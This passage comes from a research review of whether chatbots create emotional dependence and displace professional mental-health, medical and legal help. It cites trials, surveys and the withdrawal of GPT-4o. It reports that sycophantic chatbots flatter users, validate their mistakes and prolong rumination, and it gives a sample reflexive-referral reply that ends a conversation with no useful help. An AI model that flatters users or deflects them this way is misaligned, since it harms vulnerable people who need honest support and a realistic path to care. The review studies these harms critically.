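| Repeated use takes the place of human relationships | Proposed, not tested |

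Other work supports parts of the loop. The simulation by Williams and colleagues reproduced the training step with artificial users, and OpenAI suspects that user ratings contributed to its sycophantic update. But OpenAI withdrew that update within days, even though users in its A/B test had seemed to like it. Bad publicity, lawsuits and a company's own standards can interrupt the loop. Testing whether repeated use affects human relationships requires experiments that last longer than one conversation.

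### Three weeks of agreement

Some of the same researchers ran such an experiment with the team that had tested warm models, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). They also fixed the main weakness of the earlier comparison by adding a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without taking a side. Software removed validating language from its replies.

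They began with single conversations. In one study, 592 people discussed a personal problem with an agreeable or a neutral chatbot, then imagined taking it to a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the agreeable chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand (0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had talked about the problem enough (0.26). After her evening chat, the woman might feel no need to ring her best friend, even if she isn't avoiding her.

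The main trial assigned 1,364 adults to an agreeable, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks on topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Ibrahim and colleagues chose situations in which the user might be making a mistake, so that uncritical agreement could be harmful.

Participants with the agreeable chatbot became almost as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group. They also rated their satisfaction with real social contact lower than the neutral group did (5.51 compared with 5.70), but they spent as much time with other people.

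The researchers attribute the fall in social satisfaction to the chatbot changing participants' standard of comparison. In the neutral group, participants felt better understood by people than by the chatbot by 0.56 points, but in the agreeable group the gap was only 0.13. Statistically, this narrower gap accounted for about 41% of the fall. This kind of analysis cannot prove the order of causes, because the researchers did not control how understood participants felt.

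The effects are small, and the satisfaction result came from an exploratory measure. The group without a chatbot filled in only the first and last surveys, so it can't be compared with the other groups on weekly measures such as social satisfaction. The trial can therefore show that people were less satisfied with an agreeable chatbot than with a neutral one, but not that they were less satisfied than people with no chatbot.

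Another experiment with 1,099 people found that one agreeable conversation, compared with a neutral one, did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This does not directly contradict the *Science* experiments, because the questions differed, but it raises the possibility that some of the earlier effect came from the chatbot that condemned people.

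Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three styles without labels. Most (54.6%) wanted to continue with the agreeable one, mainly because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. A large minority preferred something else, which supports letting people choose a less agreeable chatbot, though not everyone is likely to choose one.

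### Assigned chatbots and self-chosen hours

A trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI measured emotional dependence more directly. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice).

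At the end of the study, participants reported their loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (including distress at separation from it) and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences. The table gives the estimated effects, adjusted for participants' starting scores. A negative number is a good result in every column except contact with people.

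| Comparison | Who decided | Loneliness | Contact with people | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | Researchers | −0.04 | No clear effect | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Expressive voice instead of text | Researchers | −0.03 | No clear effect | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics instead of a free choice | Researchers | +0.03 | No clear effect | −0.06 | −0.03 |
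| More time per day | Participants | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The bottom row supports headlines about heavy use and loneliness, but it is the weakest evidence of cause because participants chose how long to spend with ChatGPT. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user spent almost 28. Someone whose marriage broke down in the second week might have become lonelier and chatted more as a result. Adjusting for loneliness at the start of the study would not remove that problem.

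Even the upper rows don't simply compare randomly assigned groups. Fang and colleagues adjusted the results for time spent, which the assignment had influenced. People used text for 4.4 minutes a day and the expressive voice for 6.2. This adjustment can distort the comparison because it matches people on something that happened after the experiment began. The advantages of voice also shrank or disappeared among those who used it longest.

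Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so there was no comparison group without one. Average loneliness and contact with people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Most participants scored low for emotional dependence when the researchers first measured it, after a week of use. The average was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

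One exploratory result is directly about mirroring. In text conversations, ChatGPT disclosed about as much about "itself" as participants disclosed about themselves, while with voice the two amounts differed more. Fang and colleagues suggest that this closer match might help explain why people who used text became more dependent than those who used voice. That is possible, but text also differed from voice in other ways, and nobody varied the matching on its own.

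The trial borrowed its software for detecting emotional content in conversations and its method for estimating time spent from a companion study of how people use ChatGPT (Phang et al., 2025). Such tools can find signs of emotional use among people who never joined a study. But records of ordinary use, like the bottom row of the table, reflect what people chose for themselves.

### When liking falls and wanting rises

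Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something from wanting it. A gambler may enjoy slot machines less each month and still feel a stronger urge to play them. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, looked for this pattern in 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

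The researchers controlled how hard the chatbot tried to form a relationship. They first found a pattern in the model's internal activity that went with humour, simulated emotion, claims of personal experience and signs of interest in the user. While the model was writing, software changed its activity like this:

new activity = old activity + λ × pattern

The chatbot behaved like an eager friend at λ = 1, as usual at 0, and coldly and formally at −1. This method gives finer control than a written instruction, and participants can't override it in conversation. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either emotional topics or British politics, and gave some of the chatbots a memory of earlier chats.

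After the first conversation, people rated the friendly versions (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with friendly ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. The friendly versions also made people more interested in having an AI companion in future.

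Liking and attachment both peaked at a moderate level of friendliness, about λ = 0.5, and the friendliest version put people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28. Memory mostly made no difference, even though participants noticed it. It may make a chatbot more agreeable, as other studies found, without making people more attached.

Kirk and colleagues sorted every participant into one of four groups by whether their liking and wanting had gone up or down. In 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers call a sign of dependency forming. This does not mean that 23% became dependent, because small changes in opposite directions could put a person in this group.

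The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who got a friendly chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that roughly 21% of people with a cold, formal chatbot showed it, compared with 25% of those with a friendly one. When the chatbot was friendly and the topics were emotional, one extra person in every 11 showed it.

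After four weeks, the researchers detected no effect of the friendly versions on people's emotional or social health. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Dependence by definition involves harm, so the trial found at most some elements of it. Kirk and colleagues think the chatbot may take time from healthier activities, which is a milder concern than addiction.

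To avoid relying only on questionnaires, the researchers also let participants choose whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end. About 44% did. A separate group that had talked to it only once, a month earlier, was about half as likely to say goodbye, but people were not assigned to the two groups at random. Saying goodbye is also ordinary politeness, and people often did it with the coldest version of the chatbot too.

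The feeling of being understood grew over three weeks in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues but declined over four weeks in this one, fastest with the friendliest chatbots. The first study varied how much the chatbot agreed with users, while the second varied how friendly it was. Perhaps people tire of a machine's jokes and claimed feelings sooner than of being told they are right. The models and topics also differed, so this is only a guess, but a trial that varied agreement and friendliness separately could test it.

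None of the trials covered here directly tested whether mirroring causes dependence. Ibrahim and colleagues varied how much the chatbot agreed with users, but they measured preferences and satisfaction. Fang and colleagues did measure emotional dependence, but they varied voice and conversation topic instead of agreement.

### How reliance grows

*Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examined how people develop a habit of using chatbots when nobody sets them a schedule, as trials do. It followed 18 adults in the United States who already used chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. All 18 gave an interview, eight also kept a diary for four weeks, and some joined focus groups or gave a second interview.

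Most had started with practical tasks, such as work, school assignments or planning, and over time began to ask about relationships, vent or look for ways to cope. One could not remember how it had started, and noticed it only when a conversation upset her more than she expected. The woman with the sister might have begun by asking for help with the form for her father's care.

The participants described real help. They could reach a chatbot at once, at little cost, and talk without being judged, and it helped them find words for what they felt. Some did not want to burden friends who had troubles of their own. A remote worker with few contacts used Claude as a "pseudo friend". For most participants, the chatbot filled gaps in their support, such as when a therapist was not available.

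Some of the same people were uneasy. Their sessions lasted from fifteen minutes to four hours, sometimes with the chat open while they cooked or worked. One said the chatbot encouraged her to keep dissecting situations she would have got over faster without it. Another found that its questions made her spiral, until talking to a human therapist settled the matter. Several complained that the chatbot always tried to have the last word, even after they had told it to stop.

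Many participants also noticed the flattery and wrote instructions against it. They still had to keep correcting the chatbot, which is hardest when a person is upset. Others limited their use or stopped altogether, so growing reliance can be reversed.

Vecchione and colleagues argue that dependence is a predictable result of products designed to keep people talking. Their interviews make this plausible but cannot establish it, because they chose people who already used chatbots for support and had no comparison group using a differently designed chatbot. They also say they began with the view that current rules for such uses are inadequate. The study is best at showing how a habit can grow without someone deciding to start it, and why they might continue despite doubts.

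Much of the study's most striking evidence, including its clearest description of dependence, comes from one man, who sometimes chatted for hours. When he cut back, he noticed "a little bit of withdrawal" and came to see his use as an addiction. He also had a romantic relationship with a persona he had created in ChatGPT, though he knew it was not real.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

The same man had built his chatbot persona on GPT-4o. He said OpenAI "lobotomized" the persona when the company withdrew the model. It began to refuse subjects he used to discuss with it freely. He tried to recreate it on another company's platform, but described the result as "a xerox of a Xerox".

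He failed because a persona is only partly text, such as instructions and notes about past conversations, and a user can copy only some of that text. The rest of the persona is in the model's weights, which belong to the company. A user can spend months shaping the text and still lose the character overnight when the company changes the weights.

His reaction looks like attachment, because having another capable chatbot did not console him. It is harder to say whether it was also dependence. The editorial on irreplaceable AI warns against confusing a disorder with an understandable response to loss. People grieve for friends without having been harmed by the friendship. We would need to know how long his distress lasted, and whether it kept him from working, sleeping or seeing other people.

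Others had reacted this way before him. Vecchione and colleagues cite research by De Freitas and colleagues (2024) on an update to Replika, a companion app, after which some users felt that their companion was no longer the same and responded with something like grief. Such accounts show that the loss can be real to the person who suffers it, but we cannot tell from them how many of GPT-4o's users felt it, because those who switched models without a thought had no reason to speak up.

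The case is hard because the qualities that made people attached to GPT-4o overlap with the sycophancy that made it risky. Keeping the model would have spared the man his loss, but it would have left others exposed to its faults and might have made him more attached. Removing it hurt people who had only used it in the way its design encouraged.

Companies could at least make such changes easier on users. Vecchione and colleagues want them to document every change to a model, and cite researchers who call for safer transitions when a chatbot relationship ends. Advance notice would give people time to save their conversations and perhaps to tell a friend what they are about to lose. A right to refuse changes would go too far, because if the woman could have kept the version that took her side, OpenAI could not have removed its sycophantic update from her account in April 2025.

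## Whether chatbots displace professional help

Someone who rarely uses a chatbot may still cancel a doctor's appointment after one reassuring answer, so evidence about dependence does not settle whether chatbots keep people from professional help. Displacement is also harder to study than dependence, because measuring it requires estimating what people would have done without chatbots.

### What counts as displacement

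Calling missed or delayed help displacement requires knowing what the person would have done without a chatbot. The table lists four possibilities for the woman who quarrels with her sister.

| | Without a chatbot | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | She sees a counsellor in March | She goes in September, or never |
| Supplementing care | She sees a counsellor in March | She sees the counsellor in March and chats between sessions |
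| Filling a gap | She sees nobody, because she can't afford it | She sees nobody, and chats |
| Leading into care | She sees nobody | The chats persuade her to see a counsellor |

When a woman talks to a chatbot every evening and sees no counsellor, the chatbot may have displaced a counsellor or filled a gap where she had no other help. The two cases look the same from the outside, but taking the chatbot away might send her to a counsellor in the first case and would leave her with nothing in the second.

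Displacement is not always harmful either. Some appointments achieve little, and a person who skips one after good advice has saved time and money.

### An invented example

In this invented example, 1,000 distressed people use a chatbot. Without chatbots, 300 of them would have seen a professional. With chatbots, 40 of those 300 don't see one, but 30 of the other 700 do.

| | Saw a professional | Did not | Total |
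|---|---|---|---|
| Would have seen one without chatbots | 260 | 40 | 300 |
| Would not have seen one | 30 | 670 | 700 |
| Total | 290 | 710 | 1,000 |

The net loss is only 10 people, but chatbots displaced professional help for 40. If those 40 were seriously ill and the 30 who gained help had mild worries, the net figure would greatly understate the harm.

A survey of these users would give only the bottom row, showing that 290 saw a professional and 710 did not. The result would be the same if chatbots had changed nobody's behaviour or if they had displaced help for 200 people and led 190 others into care.

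Comparing chatbot users with non-users helps less than one might expect, because non-users tend to be less distressed. Suppose 290 of 1,000 users saw a professional, but 300 would have done so without chatbots. If only 200 of 1,000 non-users saw one, chatbots would appear to have sent 90 extra people into care, when they had actually kept 10 people from getting it.

An experiment that gave chatbots to a random half of a large group could measure the net fall in the use of professional help. It would need more than 30,000 people in each half to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 29%. That result would still be consistent with anywhere from 10 to 300 displaced people per thousand, because chatbots could also lead other people to professional help. To estimate how many were displaced, researchers would also have to ask people what they would have done without a chatbot, which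 people can only guess.

### How many people use chatbots for their mental health

The research organisation RAND surveyed Americans aged 12 to 21 twice in 2025. The first survey took place in February and March (PhillyVoice, *1 in 8 young Americans use ChatGPT or other AI bots*, 2025). It asked 1,058 young people whether they had sought advice or help from AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous, and about 13.1% had (Psychiatric Times, *Quantifying Generative AI Use for Mental Health Advice Among Adolescents*, 2025). In November, 19.2% of 1,009 people had done so (RAND, *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots*, 2026).

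RAND describes this as a rise of more than 40% over a year, although the surveys were about nine months apart. RAND also drew the participants from different panels, which may account for some of the change. Regular use may not have grown. The share of users who sought such advice at least monthly fell from 65.5% in the first survey to 42.8% in the second, which is a change from about 8.6% to 8.2% of all young people. On these figures, the growth came from people who ask a chatbot less than once a month.

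About 19.8% of the young people in the second survey had received counselling, almost the same share as had used a chatbot. These could be largely the same people or largely different ones. Health Tech World's *One in five young people rely on chatbots for health advice* (2026) reports that the researchers suspect many young people use chatbots because professionals are scarce or out of reach. Chatbots would then be filling a gap in care, but the survey did not test this explanation. In the RAND podcast *Youth Are Using Chatbots as Therapists. What Are the Risks?* (2026), lead author Ryan McBain estimated that about 40% of seriously troubled teenagers get no formal care, so there is a gap to fill.

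About 63% of the young users had told nobody that they asked chatbots for such advice. This matters for displacement because teenagers usually reach a therapist through a parent, teacher or doctor. But RAND asked whether they had told anyone about the chatbot, not whether they had told anyone about their distress. Some may have told a parent that they felt awful without mentioning ChatGPT.

Surveys differ widely on how many adults use AI for mental health, partly because researchers count different things. KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, polled 1,343 American adults in February and March 2026, and 16% said they had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, 2026) surveyed 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 in October 2025, and 35% reported using AI for mental health concerns at least one day in a typical week. Ueda's participants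 were younger and came from a commercial online panel, which probably attracts people who use the internet a lot.

People in greater distress are more likely to turn to chatbots for mental health support. For *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, Dorit Hadar Shoval and Elad Refua surveyed 584 Israeli adults, recruited in November 2025, who already used general-purpose AI. Of these, 29.3% had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health, compared with 47% of those in severe distress. The second figure comes from only 66 people, so the true share among similar users could easily be as low as 35% or as high as 59%. As UA.News' *47% of respondents with severe distress sought support from AI* notes, the researchers did not examine whether the conversations delayed professional help.

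In a survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, found that 36% thought chatbots did more to hurt people who use them for depression, 17% thought they did more to help, and a third were unsure. Adults under 30 were the most negative age group about depression, though they use chatbots for emotional support more than older adults do. The survey is part of a larger Pew Research Center report published in August, *From diagnoses to treatments* (2026), in which nearly all the people who used chatbots for health found the information helpful. People may judge their own use more kindly than other people's, but neither finding shows how many chatbot users saw a professional.

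### Chatbot users who are already in care

Several surveys have found that chatbot use is more common among people in care, which one might not expect if chatbots mainly replaced professionals. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), the paper on RAND's second survey, found that the odds of using a chatbot were 1.89 times as high among young people who had recently spoken with a physician about their mental health. In Ueda's survey, the odds were about twice as high among adults currently seeing a mental health professional as among those who had never seen one.

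This is weak evidence against displacement, because distress leads people to both chatbots and professionals. Ueda's analysis accounted for symptoms of depression and anxiety, but two people with the same score can differ in how willing they are to seek help of any kind. Using a chatbot could make people less likely to see a therapist even if chatbot users are more likely than other people to see one.

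Alex Russell of Harvard Medical School and colleagues found no such link when they surveyed 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24. HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026) reports that those who had used a chatbot for mental health support in the past month were 50% more likely to have asked friends for advice and 63% more likely to have turned to family. They were no more likely to have seen a mental health professional, even though they were about twice as likely to have symptoms of depression. One would expect people with more symptoms to see professionals more often, so this might be a weak sign of displacement. It might also mean that young adults find it easier to talk to their families than to pay for therapy.

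The most detailed evidence about people with serious problems comes from *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support in the past year. About half had thought about suicide during that year, and 71% were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. The 71% figure probably overstates the share of distressed users who are in care, because people could qualify for the survey by having had symptoms of, or treatment for, a professionally diagnosed condition.

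Participants most often said they used AI because they did not want to burden or worry another person (62.4%). About 30% said professional help was too expensive, and about 29% said it was not available soon enough. The questionnaire offered more reasons about relationships than about access, which could have skewed the results. Still, many of these people had someone they could talk to but chose not to. One said that nobody would look after her husband, who has Alzheimer's disease, if a hospital admitted her.

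People receiving professional care mostly used AI alongside it, while people without care more often used AI instead of care they would otherwise have sought. But most people in both groups reported replacing some care with AI, so a person can use it both to supplement therapy and to replace part of it. The woman, for example, might keep her monthly counselling appointment but no longer book an extra session after a bad row.

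For 16.3% of participants, AI was the only support they used, and 70% of these had thought about suicide in the past year. That is about 23 people, too few to generalise from, but displacing other support could be very dangerous for people like them. Varadarajan and colleagues say their data cannot show whether AI displaced other support or was used because there was none.

*Why Some Seek AI, Others Seek Therapists* (2025) found that students treated generative AI as a complement to therapists, while a national sample of adults treated it as a substitute. In *Like a Therapist, But Not*, Aghakhani and Rezapour (2026) examined 5,126 posts from 47 mental health communities on Reddit. Positive posts mostly came from people whose chatbots suited their goals and helped with particular tasks. People who used chatbots for companionship more often reported dependence and worsening symptoms.

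Such descriptions help explain what people want from a chatbot, but they cannot show how much professional help those people would have used without it. Someone who calls her chatbot a supplement to therapy might otherwise have gone to therapy twice as often, while someone who calls it her therapist might not have seen a human therapist even without it.

### Asking whether people see professionals less

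Ueda came closest to measuring displacement of mental health care. Of the people who used AI weekly for mental health, 511 had seen a mental health professional at some point. Ueda asked them whether they had seen professionals less often, about as often or more often since they began using AI for this purpose.

| Group | Less often | About the same | More often |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 511 | 28.4% | 57.3% | 14.3% |
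| Currently seeing a professional (172) | 15.7% | 58.7% | 25.6% |
| Saw one only in the past (339) | 34.8% | 56.6% | 8.6% |
| Heavy AI users (83) | 50.6% | 37.3% | 12.0% |
| Other AI users (428) | 24.1% | 61.2% | 14.7% |

Twice as many people reported a fall in their use of professional help as reported a rise, as we would expect if chatbots displaced more care than they led to. Heavy users, who used AI for mental health every day or for long sessions several times a week, rated its help on average about as highly as that of a human professional.

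But Ueda asked what had changed since people started using AI, so the answers don't show that AI caused the change. Therapy ends for many reasons, such as recovery, a new job, a lost insurance plan or a therapist who moves away. Someone who finished a successful course of therapy and then took up a chatbot would correctly answer "less often". People without notable symptoms of depression or anxiety were slightly more likely to report a decrease than people with them (30.5% compared with 26.0%), so recovery may well explain some of the answers. Losing a therapist could also lead people to use chatbots heavily.

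The difference between current and past clients is even less informative. A person who gave up therapy after discovering chatbots is by definition a past client, and one who started therapy last month is a current client, so grouping people this way partly groups them by how they would answer.

Ueda also did not ask the roughly 127 weekly AI users who had never seen a professional about any change. The table therefore omits anyone in this group who would have contacted a therapist but talked to ChatGPT instead.

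In a KFF survey, 42% of people who had used AI for mental health advice in the past year said they later followed up with a mental health professional. Medical Economics (2026) describes the remaining 58% as having skipped the follow-up, which suggests they missed care that they needed and could have had. Some may have had a passing worry that needed no appointment. Others probably had no access to a professional, since 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults. Many of the 42% would presumably have seen a professional even if they hadn't used AI. The result also comes from only 234 people and has a margin of error of 8 percentage points.

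None of these surveys followed people over time or checked their answers against appointment records. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) called for research on whether frequent chatbot use delays help-seeking, and Ueda repeated the call for long-term studies a year later. Such a study would need to record people's care before they began using a chatbot, so that researchers could tell whether any decline in care had started before the chatbot use. It would also need a comparison group with similar distress and access to care.

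### Whether support from a chatbot changes where people turn next

A chatbot could draw someone away from other people without her deciding to use it for support. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (June 2026), Shi, Fang and colleagues compare the process to how a friendship forms at work. Two colleagues work on a task together, one mentions a personal trouble, the other responds warmly, and after that they talk about more than work. Similarly, a person who asks a chatbot for help with a tense email may complain about the colleague it is for and get a sympathetic reply.

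The pleasant surprise makes her expect more from the chatbot, so she turns to it sooner the next time. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices make it easier to choose the same thing again and harder to choose anything else. They think the effect is stronger with a chatbot than with a colleague, who is sometimes busy or distracted.

Their main evidence is an additional result from the four-week ChatGPT trial of 981 people by Fang and colleagues. At the start and the end, participants said whether they would prefer to talk to a human or an AI about personal issues. Among those assigned personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. The changes were 5.4% and 9.5% among those who could talk about anything, and neither preference changed much among those assigned impersonal topics.

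Participants were randomly assigned and all used the same chatbot for the same period, so the trial is good evidence that personal conversations shifted their preferences. But it did not measure professional help. "A human" could be a therapist, a husband or a best friend, and the question did not distinguish between them. A participant who came to prefer the chatbot to her best friend would change her answer even if she had never meant to see a counsellor.

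Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that stated preferences may not match behaviour, and the trial's other results give some reason to doubt that they do. Preferences shifted more among people assigned to personal topics than among people who could talk about anything, but the two groups did not clearly differ in their contact with others. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, an agreeable chatbot similarly changed whom people wanted to ask for advice but not how much time they spent with others.

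### How a chatbot could delay help

People often look for help when distress becomes hard to bear. Suppose the woman has a terrible row with her sister at eleven at night and decides to ring a counsellor in the morning. If she then talks to a chatbot until she feels calm, she may no longer feel the urgency that would have made her call, even though the row and the pattern behind it remain unresolved. The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues offers some support for this, since people felt more strongly that they had talked about a problem enough after an agreeable chat than after a neutral one. However, the experiment concerned friends and relatives, and the effect was small.

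Saini and Bailen's point about friends losing patience also applies here. A friend who has listened to complaints about the same sister for five weeks may finally say, "I think you should talk to someone about this." A chatbot may also suggest a counsellor, but it will keep responding if the user ignores the suggestion.

The wish not to burden others could strengthen this effect. Varadarajan and colleagues cite experiments by Zhao and Epley in which people underestimated how willing others were to help and overestimated how inconvenient helping would be. Someone who always takes her troubles to a chatbot has fewer chances to discover this, and her friends are less likely to notice if she gets worse.

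A chatbot can displace professional help only for someone who would otherwise have reached a professional. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 21.3% of participants used AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional about their problems. The chatbot may delay care for people who would have overcome that fear when things got bad enough, but it fills a gap for those who would have kept silent. Both groups can give the same answer on a questionnaire because they differ only in what they would have done without the chatbot.

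### How a chatbot could lead people to help

Many people don't know how to describe what is wrong. A chatbot lets them try out what they might later tell a doctor, without worrying about the listener's reaction. One participant in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues used AI to organise their thoughts before therapy sessions, but also found it hard to stop using it and was distressed about needing it.

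A chatbot may also change someone's mind about whether their problem deserves attention. About 28% of the participants had turned to AI because they did not think their concern was serious enough for professional help. Some were probably right, but a chatbot could tell others that weeks of not sleeping are a good reason to see a doctor. A single reply could lead someone who is undecided into care or away from it. KFF found that 7% of American adults had used AI to help decide whether to seek professional mental health care, nearly half of those who had used it for mental health at all.

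Stigma is harder to assess. The American Psychological Association's *Health advisory AI chatbots wellness apps mental health* (2025) notes that these products appeal to people partly because they can ease barriers such as shame, mistrust of health systems and a lack of affordable care. It adds that there is no consensus that they are qualified and able to provide such care. Avoiding shame is also different from reducing it. After telling a chatbot something, the woman may find it easier to tell a counsellor, or she may no longer feel the need to tell anyone else.

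*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study of young adults in relationships with AI companions, found that some participants used their companions to help them keep up with treatment or as temporary therapists between sessions. Others used them to work on the causes of their difficulties and gradually reduce their need for therapy, which they saw as good for their mental health. This would count as displacement, though a welcome one if they did get better. The study also cites earlier work in which people replaced their therapist with an AI companion or lost the motivation to look for a therapist.

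In the survey by Russell and colleagues, recent chatbot users were more likely to talk to friends and family. This fits the idea that chatbots make it easier to open up, but it fits equally well with the idea that some people talk about their problems more, both to chatbots and to other people.

### Doctors and lawyers

Physical health is the one area where a large survey asked people directly whether they had skipped professional help they would otherwise have sought. Gallup surveyed more than 5,500 American adults with West Health, a non-profit group, between October and December 2025. The key question, given in West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, refers to "a healthcare provider you otherwise would have seen". Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* reports that 14% of people who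 had recently used AI for health information said they had skipped such a visit in the past 30 days because of information from the AI.

Gallup's 14% figure is much better evidence of displacement than a low rate of follow-up, because it covers both the missed visit and the reason for it. It still relies on people's judgement of what they would have done. "Healthcare provider" could also include a therapist or a nurse, so the missed visits may not all have been to doctors. Gallup projects the result to 14 million adults, but 14% of the quarter of Americans who have used AI for health information would be only about nine million, so the percentage is safer to quote.

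The question did not cover whether skipping the visit was a mistake. The man who worries every evening about his headaches might otherwise have booked an unnecessary fourth appointment for the same complaint. But if his headaches had changed and the chatbot gave him the same reassurance, missing the visit could seriously harm him. Among recent users, 19% said AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures, and 11% said it had given advice they believed was unsafe. Both figures rely on users' own judgments of what was unnecessary or unsafe.

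Many more people used AI to prepare for visits or to make sense of them. About 59% had used it for their own research before seeing a doctor and 56% afterwards, and 46% said it made them more confident when talking to a provider. Poorer users often turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit. The share who had done so was 32% in households earning less than $24,000 a year, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more.

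KFF found that 58% of people who had used AI for physical health advice later followed up with a doctor or another provider. The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) concludes from several polls that AI has not stopped people from seeking medical care, since about eight in ten adults had consulted a health professional for information within a year. That rules out people abandoning doctors in large numbers. But someone who sees a doctor twice a year instead of three times still counts among the eight in ten, so the polls could easily miss displacement on the scale that Gallup found.

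None of these surveys asked about lawyers, and their results may not apply to legal help. A patient who puts off seeing a doctor can often go later if the symptoms persist. But if the woman's sister applied to a court for control of their father's affairs, the woman might ask a chatbot what to do, decide she didn't need a lawyer, and miss a deadline for objecting. She would have no symptoms to alert her, and might learn of the missed deadline only after the court had decided.

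## When a chatbot should refer someone to a professional

The same chatbot can delay care for one person and lead another to it. Much depends on whether and how it suggests outside help. Such a suggestion, called a referral, may point to a professional, a crisis line or another suitable person. Developers have written rules about referrals, and twelve American states have passed laws that require referrals when a user writes about suicide or self-harm.

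### What makes a referral adequate

Telling someone to "seek professional help" can be correct and still useless. Four things decide whether a referral is adequate.

How soon a chatbot should refer someone depends on how urgent their situation is. If they may be in danger tonight, the next reply should give them a crisis line. With someone who has felt low for months, the chatbot can ask a question or two first, but it shouldn't let another month of chats go by before suggesting professional help.

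The referral also has to fit the person's need. A crisis counsellor can help someone get through the night but cannot treat a depression that has lasted for months, and neither a counsellor nor a doctor can stop someone's sister from taking control of their father's affairs.

There must also be help that the person can reach. The phone number has to work in her country, the service has to be open, and she has to be able to pay for it.

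Finally, the chatbot can keep talking with the person after the referral, help with the first step and ask later how it went. If the woman finds that the clinic has a five-month waiting list, the chatbot should have a second suggestion.

### Three replies to one message

Suppose the woman who looks after her father writes: "I've felt flat since March. I see to Dad, go to work, come home and lie down. Nothing's wrong exactly. I just don't enjoy anything any more."

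A chatbot that makes no referral might reply, "That sounds exhausting. You do so much for everyone else. What was today like?" She may well feel better. A tester who read only this exchange might approve, because nothing in it is false or unkind. The reply becomes a problem when the chatbot writes something similar every night until September.

A chatbot might reflexively refer a distressed user by replying, "I'm sorry you're feeling this way. I can't help with mental health concerns. Please contact a licensed professional or call 988." The number 988 reaches the American suicide and crisis line, but she has not mentioned suicide. The reply also ends the conversation without telling her how to find a professional. She may conclude that she should not have brought up her feelings.

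The third reply offers support and suggests a specific step: "Not enjoying anything for months is worth seeing a doctor about, even if you can't say what's wrong. Your family doctor is a good place to start, because some physical illnesses also cause low mood. Shall we write down what has changed since March, so you can read it to the doctor? And have you had any thoughts of ending your life? If so, please call or text 988 now, and we can write the note afterward."

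| | No referral | Reflexive referral | Support with a next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Never comes | Comes before any question | Comes in the same reply as the support |
| Fit | None | A crisis line, though she has described no crisis | A family doctor, or a crisis line if her answer calls for one |
| Usable route | None | One phone number | An appointment, and a note to read out |
| Afterwards | More of the same | The chat ends | Help with the note, and a question about it later |

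Asking her directly about suicide matters because her answer determines whether she needs an appointment next week or a phone call tonight. If the chatbot waits for her to bring it up, she may not get help in time.

If she opens a new chat the next evening, the chatbot can follow up on the appointment only if its notes include it. Claude's memory leaves out health topics unless the user turns them on, so by default it might have no record of the appointment. This setting protects her privacy, but the chatbot could make the same first suggestion every evening.

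### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. The first general principle in its April edition was to maximise helpfulness and users' freedom. OpenAI has since added rules that limit how far a chatbot should go along with a user, even when that is all the user wants.

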